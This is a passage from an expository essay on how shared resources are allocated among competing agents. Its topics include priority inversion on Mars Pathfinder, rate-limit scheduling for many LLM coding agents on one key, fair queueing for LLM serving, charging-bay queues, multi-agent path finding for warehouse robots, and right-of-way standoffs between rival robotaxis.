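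Ageing, which raises a job's priority the longer it waits, limits how often newer jobs can overtake older ones. But if work keeps arriving faster than the processor can handle it, the queue grows and old ordinary jobs begin to delay new urgent ones. In a hospital, a software update that had waited since the morning could run before a ventilator alarm. An operator can exempt the top priority class from ageing, but must then keep that class small.

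Starvation can also occur when an agent reserves a processor and then crashes, because everyone behind it may wait for a release that never comes. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed granting access to shared files for a limited term. The holder must renew the *lease* before the term ends or lose its rights, so nobody has to work out whether a silent holder has crashed or is only slow.

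Short leases free the resource sooner but need more renewal messages, and a brief network fault can make a healthy agent lose its place. The resource also has to check leases itself, because an agent that was cut off for a minute may not detect that its lease has run out and may go on writing to a file that now belongs to another agent.

### Urgent work behind a trivial task

Priority classes can fail even when every label is correct. NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and within days its computer began to reset itself. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, explained the cause in *What Really Happened on Mars?* (1997).

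A high-priority task distributed data from the spacecraft's internal bus, and a low-priority task gathered weather data. Both needed the same software lock, which only one task could hold at a time. Occasionally the weather task held the lock when the bus task needed it. This should have caused only a very short delay, but medium-priority tasks that did not need the lock preempted the weather task before it could release it. The bus task therefore had to wait for them as well. Another task then detected that the bus work was late and reset the computer, and the rest of that day's activities had to wait until the next day.

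This is *priority inversion*, in which medium-priority work in effect goes ahead of high-priority work because the high-priority task needs something that a low-priority task holds. The remedy is *priority inheritance*, which Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky analysed in *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (1990). While a low-priority task blocks a more important one, it takes on that task's priority. With this rule, Pathfinder's weather task would run ahead of the medium-priority tasks, release the lock and return to its old priority. The operating system already had this option, and the engineers switched it on from Earth.

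Priority inheritance does not prevent deadlock. If two tasks each hold a lock that the other needs, a higher priority helps neither of them. Sha and colleagues describe a stricter protocol that prevents this, but it requires designers to know in advance which tasks may use which locks.

### Eleven agents on one key

Programs usually reach a commercial language model through an account key, and the provider limits how many requests and *tokens* (the pieces of text that the model reads and writes) each account may use per minute. Agents that share a key therefore share these limits. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report in *HIVEMIND* that on 15 April 2026 they started 11 uncoordinated Claude Code agents on a single Anthropic key to write test scripts for security flaws. Three stopped when their connections failed, after each had used about 45,000 tokens. A coding agent typically cannot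 resume its work after such a failure, so those tokens were wasted.

Agyemang and colleagues argue that the account had enough capacity for all 11, and that starting them five seconds apart would have saved the other three. Their scheduler, HiveMind, sits between the agents and the provider, so the agents need no changes. It limits how many requests are in progress at once, and adjusts that limit by additive increase and multiplicative decrease (AIMD): the limit rises by half a request at a time while responses are quick, and halves after an error or when responses slow down. HiveMind also tracks the provider's limits and retries failed requests after increasing delays. Each agent has a token budget, and one that uses it up has to save its state and stop.

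The main tests used a simulated provider. In a scenario modelled on the April incident, 73 per cent of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 18 per cent under HiveMind. Across the six scenarios with ten or more agents, failure rates were 73 to 100 per cent without coordination and 0 to 18 per cent under HiveMind. With five agents, none failed in either condition.

These gains probably overstate what a user would see. The simulated incident killed 73 per cent of the uncoordinated agents, while the real one killed 27 per cent. The samples are also small and the results vary. The full system lost two agents in the 11-agent scenario at first, but none when the researchers ran it again to test HiveMind's components. There were no failures in tests on two real local model servers, with or without HiveMind, so those tests showed only that it adds very little delay.

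The component tests are still informative because some of the differences are large. Without retries, 7 of 11 agents failed, and 9 failed when the limit on simultaneous requests was the only component running. Agents could also retry on their own, but if ten of them get an error and retry at the same time, they overload the service again. HiveMind spaces out their retries.

None of these tests measures the effect of priority. HiveMind has four priority levels, and within each level it first serves the job it estimates will use the fewest tokens. Each task gets its priority on submission, and Agyemang and colleagues leave automatic adjustment to future work, so a steady supply of critical tasks could keep the rest waiting indefinitely. The design could also reproduce the Pathfinder problem. If a critical task can't start without the result of a low-priority one, a steady supply of normal tasks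 would hold up both.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* advises customers to avoid much of this contention by running each priority tier on separate infrastructure, so that background agents cannot use capacity meant for agents that serve people. Where the tiers still share a model, it suggests denying tools to low-priority agents when load gets too high. Separate pools are simple and predictable, but they leave capacity idle whenever one tier has little work. Verma and colleagues estimated that a typical Borg cluster would need 20 to 30 per cent more machines if production and other work ran on separate machines.

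### Fair shares of a language model

Agents of equal priority still need a rule for sharing a model. Giving each agent the same number of requests would work poorly, since one request may need a single word and another a long report. The server also cannot reserve the right amount of time for each request, because it does not know in advance how long the answer will be.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) adapt fair queueing to this problem in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*. Their scheduler counts the tokens each client's requests use, giving output tokens more weight because they take more work. When there is room for another request, the scheduler takes one from the client with the lowest count. When a client returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises its count to at least the lowest among those waiting, so the client cannot save up unused turns and then block everyone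 else. The researchers proved a limit on the difference in service between two clients that both always have requests waiting.

However, strict turns can slow the server down. If several requests begin with the same long text, the server can process that text once and reuse the result, but only while the result is still in memory. Agents often send such requests because they repeat their instructions and history at every step. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a scheduler that lets a client run related requests together until it has used up an allowance, then serves others.

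Token counters treat a model as one resource, but an account has limits on both requests and tokens. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed a rule for such cases in *Dominant Resource Fairness*. An agent's *dominant resource* is the one it uses the largest fraction of, and the rule makes these fractions as equal as possible across agents.

HiveMind's default settings for Anthropic assume limits of 50 requests and 80,000 tokens per minute. Suppose agent A's requests use 800 tokens each, agent B's use 4,000, and each agent would send as many as it was allowed.

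| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of request limit used by one request | 2% | 2% |
| Share of token limit used by one request | 1% | 5% |
| Requests per minute if each limit is split in half | 25 | 10 |
| Requests per minute under dominant resource fairness | 33⅓ | 13⅓ |

A's dominant resource is requests and B's is tokens. Under the rule, A gets two thirds of the requests and B gets two thirds of the tokens. Both do better than if they split each limit in half, because an even split would leave each agent with unused capacity that the other needs.

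Ghodsi and colleagues also proved that a user cannot gain by misstating what its tasks require. If B claimed to need 5,000 tokens per request, its measured share would rise faster, and it would get fewer than 11 requests per minute instead of 13⅓. But an owner can still gain by registering the same agent twice, as with fair queueing.

### What order should a charging bay use?

Preemption is slower and less reliable at a charging bay than on a processor, which matters for the choice of rule. A scheduler can interrupt a program in a fraction of a second, but a car has to unplug and drive away before the next one can connect. When a lease on a bay expires, the charger can cut the power but cannot move the car, so preemption fails if the car does not leave.

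Serving agents in order of arrival requires the least information, but serving the emptiest battery first may prevent a vehicle from being stranded where it could harm others. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock in San Francisco and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A charger queue would have helped only if those cars had tried to charge earlier. Serving the emptiest battery first also rewards companies that let their vehicles run low, even if the charger reads the true level through the cable. One compromise is to give priority only below a safety threshold, say 5 per cent, and to limit how often a vehicle may use it.

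Reservations let a vehicle plan its route around a charge and avoid waiting for a bay. But software can easily make many bookings, so a fleet may reserve five bays and use one. Reservations work better as leases that expire, so that if a van has not arrived ten minutes after its slot begins, the bay goes to the next vehicle. Each missed booking still leaves the bay idle for ten minutes, so an operator may also want to limit how many open bookings a fleet can have.

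The fourth option is to serve the vehicle that leaves soonest. For a single processor, Liu and Layland proved in 1973 that the equivalent rule, *earliest deadline first*, meets every deadline if any order can, provided that the scheduler can interrupt jobs freely. This rule would also have charged A and D in time. It would not decide which of the three delivery vans goes first, because all their routes start at six.

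Serving the earliest deadline first can work badly when not everyone can finish in time. Suppose two vans are waiting for a single bay at two o'clock. One needs three hours of charging but leaves at four, and the other needs two hours and leaves at half past four. The rule gives the bay to the first van, which leaves with an hour of charging still to do. The second van then has only half an hour to charge, although it could have finished if it had gone first. A scheduler should therefore check which deadlines it can meet before it sorts by them.

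### One queue for drivers and fleets

Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in San Diego on 1 September 2026 (KGTV, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*, 2026) and expanded its coverage on 27 October. By early November, owners of electric cars were reporting that large numbers of robotaxis used public fast chargers and forced other drivers to queue (Hsu, *Waymo fleet crowds San Diego chargers, straining EV access*, 2026). Local politicians called for tighter oversight. Cimino, in *Voitures autonomes* (2026), described the problem as totally unexpected. The drivers who complained can see the robotaxis in the bays, but they cannot tell how full the chargers would be without them.

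Robotaxis that take their place in line break no rule, but arrival order treats each car equally, so an owner with many cars gets many turns. In the same way, a program with five connections gets five sixths of a link it shares with a program that has one. Suppose eight robotaxis reach a station with six bays just before two private cars, and every charge takes half an hour. In arrival order, two robotaxis and both private cars wait. If each owner instead gets a turn before anyone gets a second one, both private cars start charging immediately and four robotaxis wait. The total waiting time is the same, since four cars wait half an hour under either rule.

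Queues also deter human drivers more than robotaxi fleets. A driver loses time by waiting, while an empty robotaxi loses only the fares it could have earned, which may be close to nothing at a quiet time of day. Fleets can also move much of their charging to the night more easily than most drivers. A station could therefore limit the number of bays fleets use during the day and lift the limit after midnight.

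Better planning within a fleet might prevent some queues from forming. Perukari and Khoroshevskaya (2025), in *Resilient and Efficient Allocation for Large-Scale Autonomous Fleets via Decentralized Coordination*, simulated 200 to 2,000 electric vehicles on street maps of Austin and Chicago. Each vehicle predicts its energy use from distance, congestion and temperature, and then requests enough charge to make running short unlikely. It aims for

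r = μ + zσ,

where μ is the predicted use, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and z depends on the accepted risk. For a 5 per cent risk, z is about 1.64. A vehicle that expects to use 60 kilowatt-hours, with an uncertainty of 10, aims for about 76. If better information cuts the uncertainty to 5, it aims for about 68, which leaves 8 kilowatt-hours for others. The vehicles then exchange proposed allocations with their neighbours and adjust them until the totals roughly fit each station's capacity.

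With this method, 0.7 per cent of vehicles ran short of energy, compared with 1.5 per cent when they did not use information about their own trips. The figure was 0.3 per cent under a central planner and 2 per cent under a simple rule that served vehicles until each station was full. Perukari and Khoroshevskaya call the simple rule first come, first served, but it took the vehicles in random order, so the result is weak evidence about real queues.

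The simulated stations also had enough capacity in total, so the vehicles only had to spread out among them. In a shortage, some vehicles would go without, and the method would favor any that exaggerated its uncertainty. A vehicle in the example that claimed an uncertainty of 10 when the true figure was 5 would ask for 8 kilowatt-hours more than it needed. This matters little within a single fleet, whose owner gains nothing from the exaggeration, but rival fleets sharing the chargers would have the same reason to exaggerate as the users who mark every job urgent.

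## How do robots with crossing paths decide which one yields?

Robots on a shared floor compete for whole paths rather than single slots such as a charging bay. *Multi-agent path finding* is the problem of planning routes for many robots so that no two collide.

The survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025) describes the usual version of the problem, in which the floor is a *graph*, a set of places with connections between some of them. Each robot has a start and a goal, and at each time step it either moves to a neighbouring place or waits. Two robots have a *vertex collision* if they are in the same place at the same step. They have a *swap collision* if they exchange neighbouring places in one step, because they would meet halfway. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) lists stricter versions, including one that forbids a robot from entering a place that another robot occupied one step earlier.

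Planners usually minimise either the sum of all arrival times or the time the last robot arrives. On a grid, each robot can move in four directions or wait, so ten robots have almost ten million joint choices per step. Yu and LaValle proved in 2013 that finding the best plan is NP-hard on both measures. Geft and Halperin showed in *Refined Hardness of Distance-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2022) that minimising the total distance travelled stays NP-hard on two-dimensional grids with several empty cells. Earlier proofs for two-dimensional grids required that only one cell be empty, which is unrealistic for a warehouse.

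Some related problems are easier. If all lanes are two-way, a computer can quickly find a collision-free plan whenever one exists, though the robots may take longer than necessary to follow it. For robots placed at random on a grid, *Expected 1.x-Makespan-Optimal MAPF on Grids in Low-Poly Time* (2024) describes fast methods that get the last robot to its goal within a small factor of the best possible time. If the robots are interchangeable, standard network-flow methods can minimise the time of the last arrival. But *Goal Staying Makes Sum-of-Costs Anonymous Multi-Agent Path Finding NP-Hard* (2026) shows that minimising the sum of arrival times is NP-hard even for interchangeable robots if they stay at their goals.

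Operators of large fleets therefore settle for good plans they can compute in time. The simplest way to get such a plan is to rank the robots.

### Planning in a fixed order

In *prioritised planning*, which Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez proposed in 1987, the highest-ranked robot plans its shortest route as if it were alone. The second robot plans the shortest route that avoids the first, the third avoids both, and so on. The lower-ranked robot therefore always yields, and the method is fast because each robot plans only once.

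It can fail with just two robots. Suppose a corridor has cells 1 to 5 in a row and a bay beside cell 3. Robot A has to go from 1 to 5, and robot B from 5 to 1. If A plans first, it drives straight through and reaches cell 3 at step 2. B can let A pass only by entering the bay, but it needs two steps to reach cell 3 and a third to enter the bay, so it would meet A at cell 3. If B plans first, A has the same problem. Both orders fail, yet there is a joint plan that works:

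| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Robot B | 5 | 4 | 3 | bay | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A waits one step so that B can reach the bay, and then B lets A pass. The arrival times add up to 11 steps, compared with 8 if each robot had the corridor to itself. No ranking can produce this plan, because a ranking makes the same robot yield every time, and here each robot yields once.

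Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018), in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, proved that some solvable cases can't be solved with any fixed priority order, and that others can be solved with only one. Suppose B started in cell 3 and only had to reach cell 2. If A planned first, B would step into the bay, let A pass and come back. If B planned first, it would park in cell 2 and A could never get past.

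Any priority order works if every robot can wait at its start and its goal without blocking the others, because in the worst case the robots can travel one at a time. Warehouse designers can often arrange this by placing parking spots and workstations beside the lanes. The corridor doesn't meet this condition because each robot's start is the other's goal.

The order also affects how good the plan is. In tests by Ma and colleagues, ranking robots with the shortest routes first gave lower total travel times than ranking those with the longest routes first. But it failed more often than the other fixed orders, because robots that arrived early parked in the way of the rest.

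### Settling one collision at a time

*Conflict-based search*, which Sharon, Stern and colleagues described in 2015, does not rank the robots at all. It works as follows:

1. Give every robot its shortest route, ignoring the others.
2. Look for a collision. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, make two copies of the plan. In one, forbid the first robot to be in that place at that step, and in the other, forbid the second robot. Find the affected robot a new shortest route in each copy.
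4. Take the copy with the lowest total travel time, out of all those not yet examined, and return to step 2.

In the corridor, the first collision is in cell 3 at step 2. If the planner keeps A out of that cell at step 2, A waits one step but would then have to swap places with B between cells 2 and 3, so the planner splits the plan again. The plans it tries with totals of 8, 9 and 10 steps all contain collisions, and it then finds a collision-free plan with a total of 11.

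Each ban applies to one robot at one place and one moment, as *A Conflict-Based Search Framework for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) explains, so robot A can yield at one point and robot B at another. The planner always continues with the plan that has the lowest sum of arrival times, so the first collision-free plan it finds has the lowest sum possible.

In the worst case, the computing time needed to guarantee an optimal plan grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ma and colleagues gave the method one minute per case on a laptop, and on a 20 by 20 grid the share of cases it solved fell towards zero as they added robots. Exact search can typically handle a few dozen robots on a crowded map and perhaps a couple of hundred on an open one. Faster variants such as *EECBS* (2020) find a plan within a chosen margin of the optimum.

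*Priority-based search*, which Ma and colleagues introduced, also starts with shortest routes and splits the plan into two branches when two robots would collide. But each branch ranks one of the two robots above the other, and the lower-ranked robot must avoid the other's entire route. The planner follows the branch with the lower total travel time and tries the other only if it finds no solution in the first.

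This saves a lot of work because the planner ranks only robots whose planned paths collide. On a large map from a computer game, it planned for 600 robots in 35 seconds on average. It examined about 183 partial rankings, although 600 robots form nearly 180,000 pairs. The test was easier than planning for a real floor because robots vanished when they reached their goals. On the small grids, where Ma and colleagues could compare the plans with optimal ones, priority-based search was never more than 4 per cent worse on average, while a fixed order was more than 5 per cent worse, and often much more.

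Priority-based search is not guaranteed to find the best plan, or any plan at all. In the corridor, it ranks A above B and finds no route for B, then tries B above A, fails again, and returns no plan.

### Deciding only the next move

Robots in a working warehouse get a new goal as soon as they reach the old one, so a complete plan soon goes out of date. Researchers call this the *lifelong* version of the problem. *Priority inheritance with backtracking* (PIBT), which Okumura, Machida and colleagues described in full in 2022, therefore plans only one step at a time. It applies priority inheritance, which fixed Mars Pathfinder, to robots that block one another.

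At each step, the robot with the highest priority picks the neighbouring cell closest to its goal. If another robot is there, that robot inherits the priority and chooses next, from cells that no robot has claimed. It may have to displace a third robot, and so on. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, the one before it backtracks and tries its next-best cell. Once the chain is settled, the highest-priority robot that has not yet chosen starts another. A robot's priority rises at every step until it reaches its goal, then drops. This ageing prevents starvation.

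PIBT guarantees that every robot eventually reaches its goal if every two neighbouring cells lie on a loop, because the robot with the highest priority can then always push the others out of its way. It does not guarantee short routes. The corridor has no loop, and PIBT fails there. If A has the higher priority, it pushes B back to cell 5, where B has nowhere left to go, and both robots are stuck.

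A newer method, LaCAM, uses PIBT to propose moves but records which arrangements of the whole fleet it has already tried. This lets it backtrack from dead ends, so it would solve the corridor case. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) adapts it to robots that keep getting new goals.

The largest tests come from the League of Robot Runners, a competition for lifelong planners. In *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe their winning 2023 entry and the problems it left open. One is finding good moves within about a second for 10,000 robots, or on a floor where robots fill 97.7 per cent of the space. Their entry uses PIBT to find a first set of moves, then uses the remaining time to improve the routes of small groups. It also penalises some directions of travel more than others, so that robots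 tend to form one-way streams. Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid laws achieved something similar by requiring one-way lanes.

Jiang and colleagues also leave open how many robots a floor should have, since extra robots add congestion as well as carrying capacity. Others have begun to automate the design of the rules. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), the coding agent Codex Astra starts from PIBT and the 2023 winner and searches for better rules, using five cases with 100 to 800 robots from the 2024 competition.

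### What warehouses do

Robots in competitions move from cell to cell in perfect sync, but real robots have to brake and turn, and they sometimes run late. According to *DeepFleet* (2025), a technical paper by Amazon Robotics, methods such as conflict-based search and PIBT often work well for abstract robots but struggle to scale when the model includes physical constraints.

One remedy is to replan every few seconds and authorise only the next part of each robot's route. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) describes a warehouse that runs 100 robots of several types this way. Every ten seconds, an on-site computer collects the robots' positions, updates the unfinished parts of their routes, resolves new conflicts and authorises the next movements. Each round of planning took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds. Over several days, the robots completed about 30,000 tasks, more than 100 per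 robot per day. The floor plan had 5,839 places, so this fleet was far less crowded than those in the hardest competition cases.

In 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed one million robots across more than 300 sites, and that a new AI model called DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. The company did not explain how it calculated the 10 per cent figure.

In the technical paper, researchers instead measured how well four versions of DeepFleet predict what robots will do. They trained the models on records from Amazon warehouses and tested them on seven days of data from seven floors not used in training. Each model forecast the robots' movements for the next 60 seconds. The researchers then compared the forecast share of travel time lost to delays caused by other robots with the actual share.

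The best model's forecast of the time robots lost to congestion was off by 3.4 per cent, and the worst model's was off by 187 per cent. If robots actually lost 20 per cent of their time, the best model would forecast about 19.3 or 20.7 per cent. Even the best model misplaced robots by almost nine metres on average, so it predicted the amount of congestion much better than the positions of individual robots.

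Such forecasts could help a planner send robots around a jam before it forms. But the paper presents rerouting and rescheduling as future uses and doesn't test travel time, so the only source for the 10 per cent gain is Amazon's own statement. The simulation for the best model uses a very simple rule for yielding, in which a robot reserves the cells it needs for its next move and waits if another robot has already reserved one of them.

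*Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (Khan, 2026) describes a newer Amazon method that treats routing as *optimal transport*, the problem of moving a whole distribution of objects to new positions as efficiently as possible overall. The method approximates the solution with a randomised version of the problem known as a Schrödinger bridge. Khan reports near-optimal routing at the scale of a fulfilment centre.

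### Robots with different owners

Amazon does not mind which of its robots yields as long as the fleet as a whole does well, but rival companies flying delivery drones through the same airspace each care whether their own drones have to yield. If the planner gives priority to robots whose delays are costly, each company has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

In *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed planners for robots with different owners. Each owner reports how much an arrival is worth and what each step costs. The planner chooses the routes with the highest total benefit and charges each owner for the harm its robot causes the others. If the routes are optimal, auction theory implies that these payments make honesty each owner's best strategy.

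However, optimal routes take too long to compute for a large fleet, and the payments generally don't deter false reports with faster planners. A fast planner examines only some of the possible plans, typically chosen using the reported costs. An owner can therefore misreport its costs to steer the search towards plans that suit its own robot, and the payment may not cancel the gain.

Friedrich and colleagues avoid this by fixing the set of candidate plans before the planner uses the reported costs. Their fastest mechanism draws 100 random rankings, runs prioritised planning on each, and picks the plan with the highest reported benefit. An owner's report can change which of the 100 plans is picked, but not which plans are candidates.

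They tested the mechanisms with up to 3,000 robots. The fast one handled large numbers of robots far better than two others based on conflict-based and priority-based search. It also produced more total benefit than a single random ranking, which they used to represent first come, first served. The European Union's 2021 regulation on drone airspace uses that rule. In one test with 1,810 robots, most payments were zero or very small, which suggests that most robots hardly got in one another's way.

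These results depend on some convenient assumptions. Robots wait off the map until they start and disappear when they arrive, so a case like the corridor cannot occur. Friedrich and colleagues also assume that owners report their goals truthfully, because a robot with a false goal would get a route to the wrong place. That is reasonable for a single trip, but if robots keep getting new goals, an owner might name a false one to keep a lane clear and then change it on the way. The mechanism also treats each robot as a separate participant, but an owner with many robots could coordinate their reports.

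Robots could hold a small auction at each conflict instead of planning whole trips. Chandra and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2023, in which only the robots in conflict bid for priority. Friedrich and colleagues object that honest bidding is best only for a robot that ignores what happens after its next move. A robot that expects to meet the same rival at the next crossing may do better by bidding strategically at the current one.

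Even when owners report honestly, the plan with the highest total benefit may treat one owner very badly, as Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) therefore looks for fair plans, and adds a mechanism under which owners do best by reporting their true cost per step.

### What shared interfaces settle

Robots from different makers can follow a common rule only if they can exchange the necessary information. VDA 5050 is a standard for connecting mobile robots to a *fleet controller*, the program that gives them orders. The German car industry's association published version 3.0 in March 2026 (VDA, 2026). The standard fixes the format of the orders and of the robots' feedback, according to *What is the VDA 5050?* by IFL, the institute that leads its technical development.

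Under version 3.0, robots can plan their own routes between waypoints and share them with the controller, as VDA explains. Operators can also mark zones with special rules. The Robot Report lists closed areas, one-way routes and areas that a robot may enter only with the controller's explicit permission as examples.

VDA 5050 makes it easier to put different makers' robots under one controller, but the controller still needs its own method for deciding which robot to hold back. The standard also does not settle what happens when two companies run separate controllers in the same building, because it covers the link between a robot and its controller, not between controllers.

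Open-RMF is an open-source system for buildings with several robot fleets. Its developers point out in ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF* that central control is not always possible because different companies may install and maintain the fleets. Each fleet sends its robots' intended movements to a shared schedule. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* explains that when the schedule detects a conflict, it notifies the fleets involved, which then negotiate. The process resembles conflict-based search. Fleets propose routes that accommodate one another, and a separate program, the judge, chooses among the combinations.

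Open-RMF lets the fleets detect conflicts and exchange proposals. Whoever installs the system still has to decide how the judge chooses among the proposals, for example by the shortest total delay or the most urgent delivery. The schedule also relies on each fleet to report truthfully where its robots are going.

Gerkey, one of the people behind Open-RMF, said in Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs* that some robot makers gave the project very limited information, either for technical reasons or because they were unwilling to share more. So the project set a low minimum, called "red light, green light", at which a fleet reports little more than its robots' positions and Open-RMF can only stop and restart them. Robots whose makers share less may therefore yield less. In the corridor, Open-RMF could make such a robot wait but could not send it into the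 bay, so the other robot would always have to make the detour.

Negotiation can also fail when several robots are sent to the same destination at once. A developer explained in *RMF Traffic occasionally fails to manage multiple robots* (2022) that no set of routes can end with two robots in one place, so this is no longer really a traffic problem. Sites therefore need a separate rule, such as a queue, to decide which robot may go to a charger or loading point first.

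## Who goes first when vehicles from rival companies meet?

Rival fleets in a building can at least follow a common schedule, but public streets have no equivalent. In late October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab blocking one another. Herger, who posted the video, called it the first three-way showdown on film, after earlier "duels" between two robotaxis.

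The fullest written account is 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a short user post on the Chinese news portal Ifeng. According to the post, the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, and the Cybercab got stuck with them. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way and moved back and forth several times without ending the standoff.

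The item blames the companies' software, which it says cannot negotiate right of way with a rival's. That is a plausible inference, but a video cannot show why a car stopped. A car may have had no room to move, or may have been waiting for advice from remote staff. Neither account includes a statement from any of the three companies or explains how the standoff ended. According to the description, one car pushed forward and another tried to give way, so the three were not all simply waiting for one another. That might have been enough with two cars, but with three in a single lane, one car reversing may not free enough space.

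A second standoff in Austin followed within days. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) relays the Cybercab passenger's account that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab as another Waymo came up behind. It was fairly clear who should yield, but the Cybercab had no room to back away. Standoffs can also happen between vehicles with the same owner. Three Waymos once blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco until an employee arrived, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*.

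### Why cautious cars can block one another

Suppose two cars meet in a lane with room for one, and each has a passing place behind it. If both wait, neither gets through. If both reverse into their passing places, each detects a clear lane, drives forward, and meets the other again. Two cars in mirror-image positions that follow the same fixed rule will make the same choice every time.

An expert in California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* points out that human drivers usually resolve standoffs with eye contact and body language, whereas self-driving cars rely on rigid rules and may hesitate when several of them meet. Differences between companies can help, because a cautious car will yield to a bold one. But if the cautious car always yields, its company has a reason to make its cars bolder, and when both companies' cars are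 bold, they get stuck just as two cautious cars would.

A *tie-breaking rule* picks one car using a fact that both can observe. On slopes too narrow for two vehicles to pass, California's vehicle code requires the vehicle going downhill to yield, and to reverse if necessary. Cars can apply this rule without communicating. On level ground, a rule could require whichever car is nearer to a passing place to reverse, but if the cars' measurements differ by a metre, each may conclude that the other should reverse. Comparing identification numbers never produces a tie, but it requires communication. If the lower number always wins, the same cars always lose, so the rule should alternate between favouring lower and higher numbers.

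A random delay requires neither communication nor a shared measurement. Suppose both cars pull back into their passing places, and each waits for a random time between zero and ten seconds. The car whose time runs out first drives through, and the other stays put when it detects the movement. If detection takes one second, there is a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²) that both cars start before noticing each other, in which case they stop and draw new times. The first car sets off after 3.3 seconds on average. A range of twenty seconds cuts the chance of a clash to about 10 per cent but doubles the average delay. Computers on early Ethernet networks shared a cable in this way, and doubled the range after each clash.

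Both methods assume that the losing car has somewhere to go. Neither would have freed the Cybercab that was stuck between two Waymos.

### Reserving a path through a junction

It is better to settle the order before the cars meet. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed a way to do this at junctions in 2004 and developed it in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). Their system replaces the traffic lights with a program called the *intersection manager*, which works as follows:

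1. An approaching car sends the manager its expected arrival time, speed, lane, direction and size.
2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of small squares and simulates the car's trip, noting which squares the car would occupy at each moment.
3. If no other car has reserved any of those squares for the same moments, the manager reserves them and confirms.
4. Otherwise it refuses. The car slows down and asks again for a later time.
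5. A car without a confirmed reservation must stop before the junction.

The grid can have as few as four squares. Suppose cars drive on the right, each spends one second in each square, and there are no safety margins.

| Request | Direction | Squares and seconds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | Northbound | South-east 10–11, north-east 11–12 | Granted |
| Car B | Eastbound | South-west 10–11, south-east 11–12 | Granted |
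| Car C | Westbound | North-east 11–12, north-west 12–13 | Refused, because A has the north-east square |
| Car C, second request | Westbound | North-east 12–13, north-west 13–14 | Granted |

Cars A and B cross each other's paths without slowing down, because B enters the south-east square just as A leaves it. Car C loses one second. The method resembles prioritised planning for warehouse robots, except that each car's rank depends on when it sends its request. The manager could also rank requests by bids, or put ambulances first, without changing the other steps.

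In the 2004 simulations, traffic lights delayed cars two to three hundred times as long as reservations did, and reservations came close to the performance of an overpass. The ratio is so large partly because the delay under reservations was close to zero. At a light that is red for half of every minute, a car arriving at a random moment waits 7.5 seconds on average, even if the road is otherwise empty. A system that cuts the delay to 0.03 seconds is 250 times better but saves the car only about 7.5 seconds. The first simulations also left out turns, which Dresner and Stone added later.

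Serving requests in order of arrival can do worse than a traffic light. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) describes such cases, including one where a side street meets a busy main road. A light holds the few cars on the side street and then lets them out together, while reservations let them out one by one, and each car interrupts traffic on the main road.

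Reservations can also go unused when cars request them too early. If a car far back in a line reserves a slot but the car in front of it has none, the car with the reservation cannot reach the junction in time, and the squares reserved for it stay empty. Dresner and Stone therefore had the manager ignore requests from beyond a certain distance, which it adjusts as traffic changes.

The system needs reliable communication, though a lost message causes a delay without making the intersection less safe, because a car that receives no confirmation stops. It also needs accurate driving, because a car that arrives half a second late may enter a square assigned to another car. Finally, rival companies have to trust the manager. If one robotaxi company ran it, that company could refuse competitors' requests slightly more often, and they would find it hard to tell this from bad luck. A city would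 be a more natural operator, with a log that every company could inspect.

The hardest requirement to meet is that nearly all traffic be automated. People cannot time their arrival to a fraction of a second, so Dresner and Stone's version for mixed traffic keeps lights for human drivers and lets automated cars with reservations cross on red. Guni Sharon and Stone later estimated that this version starts to help when about 90 per cent of cars are automated, a share no city is near. They proposed a hybrid that helps at much lower shares.

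Most cars also cannot send the necessary messages. Since about 2020, Volkswagen has sold cars in Europe that broadcast their position and speed to nearby vehicles and can warn of hazards. The United States proposed in 2017 to require radios for such messages in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. Its communications regulator adopted rules for a newer type of radio in 2024. These systems mostly carry warnings. A car can use them to announce that it is braking, but not to offer another car the right to go first. 凤凰网 reports that the three companies' robotaxis in Austin had no way to communicate or coordinate with one another in October 2026.

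### Bargaining over road space

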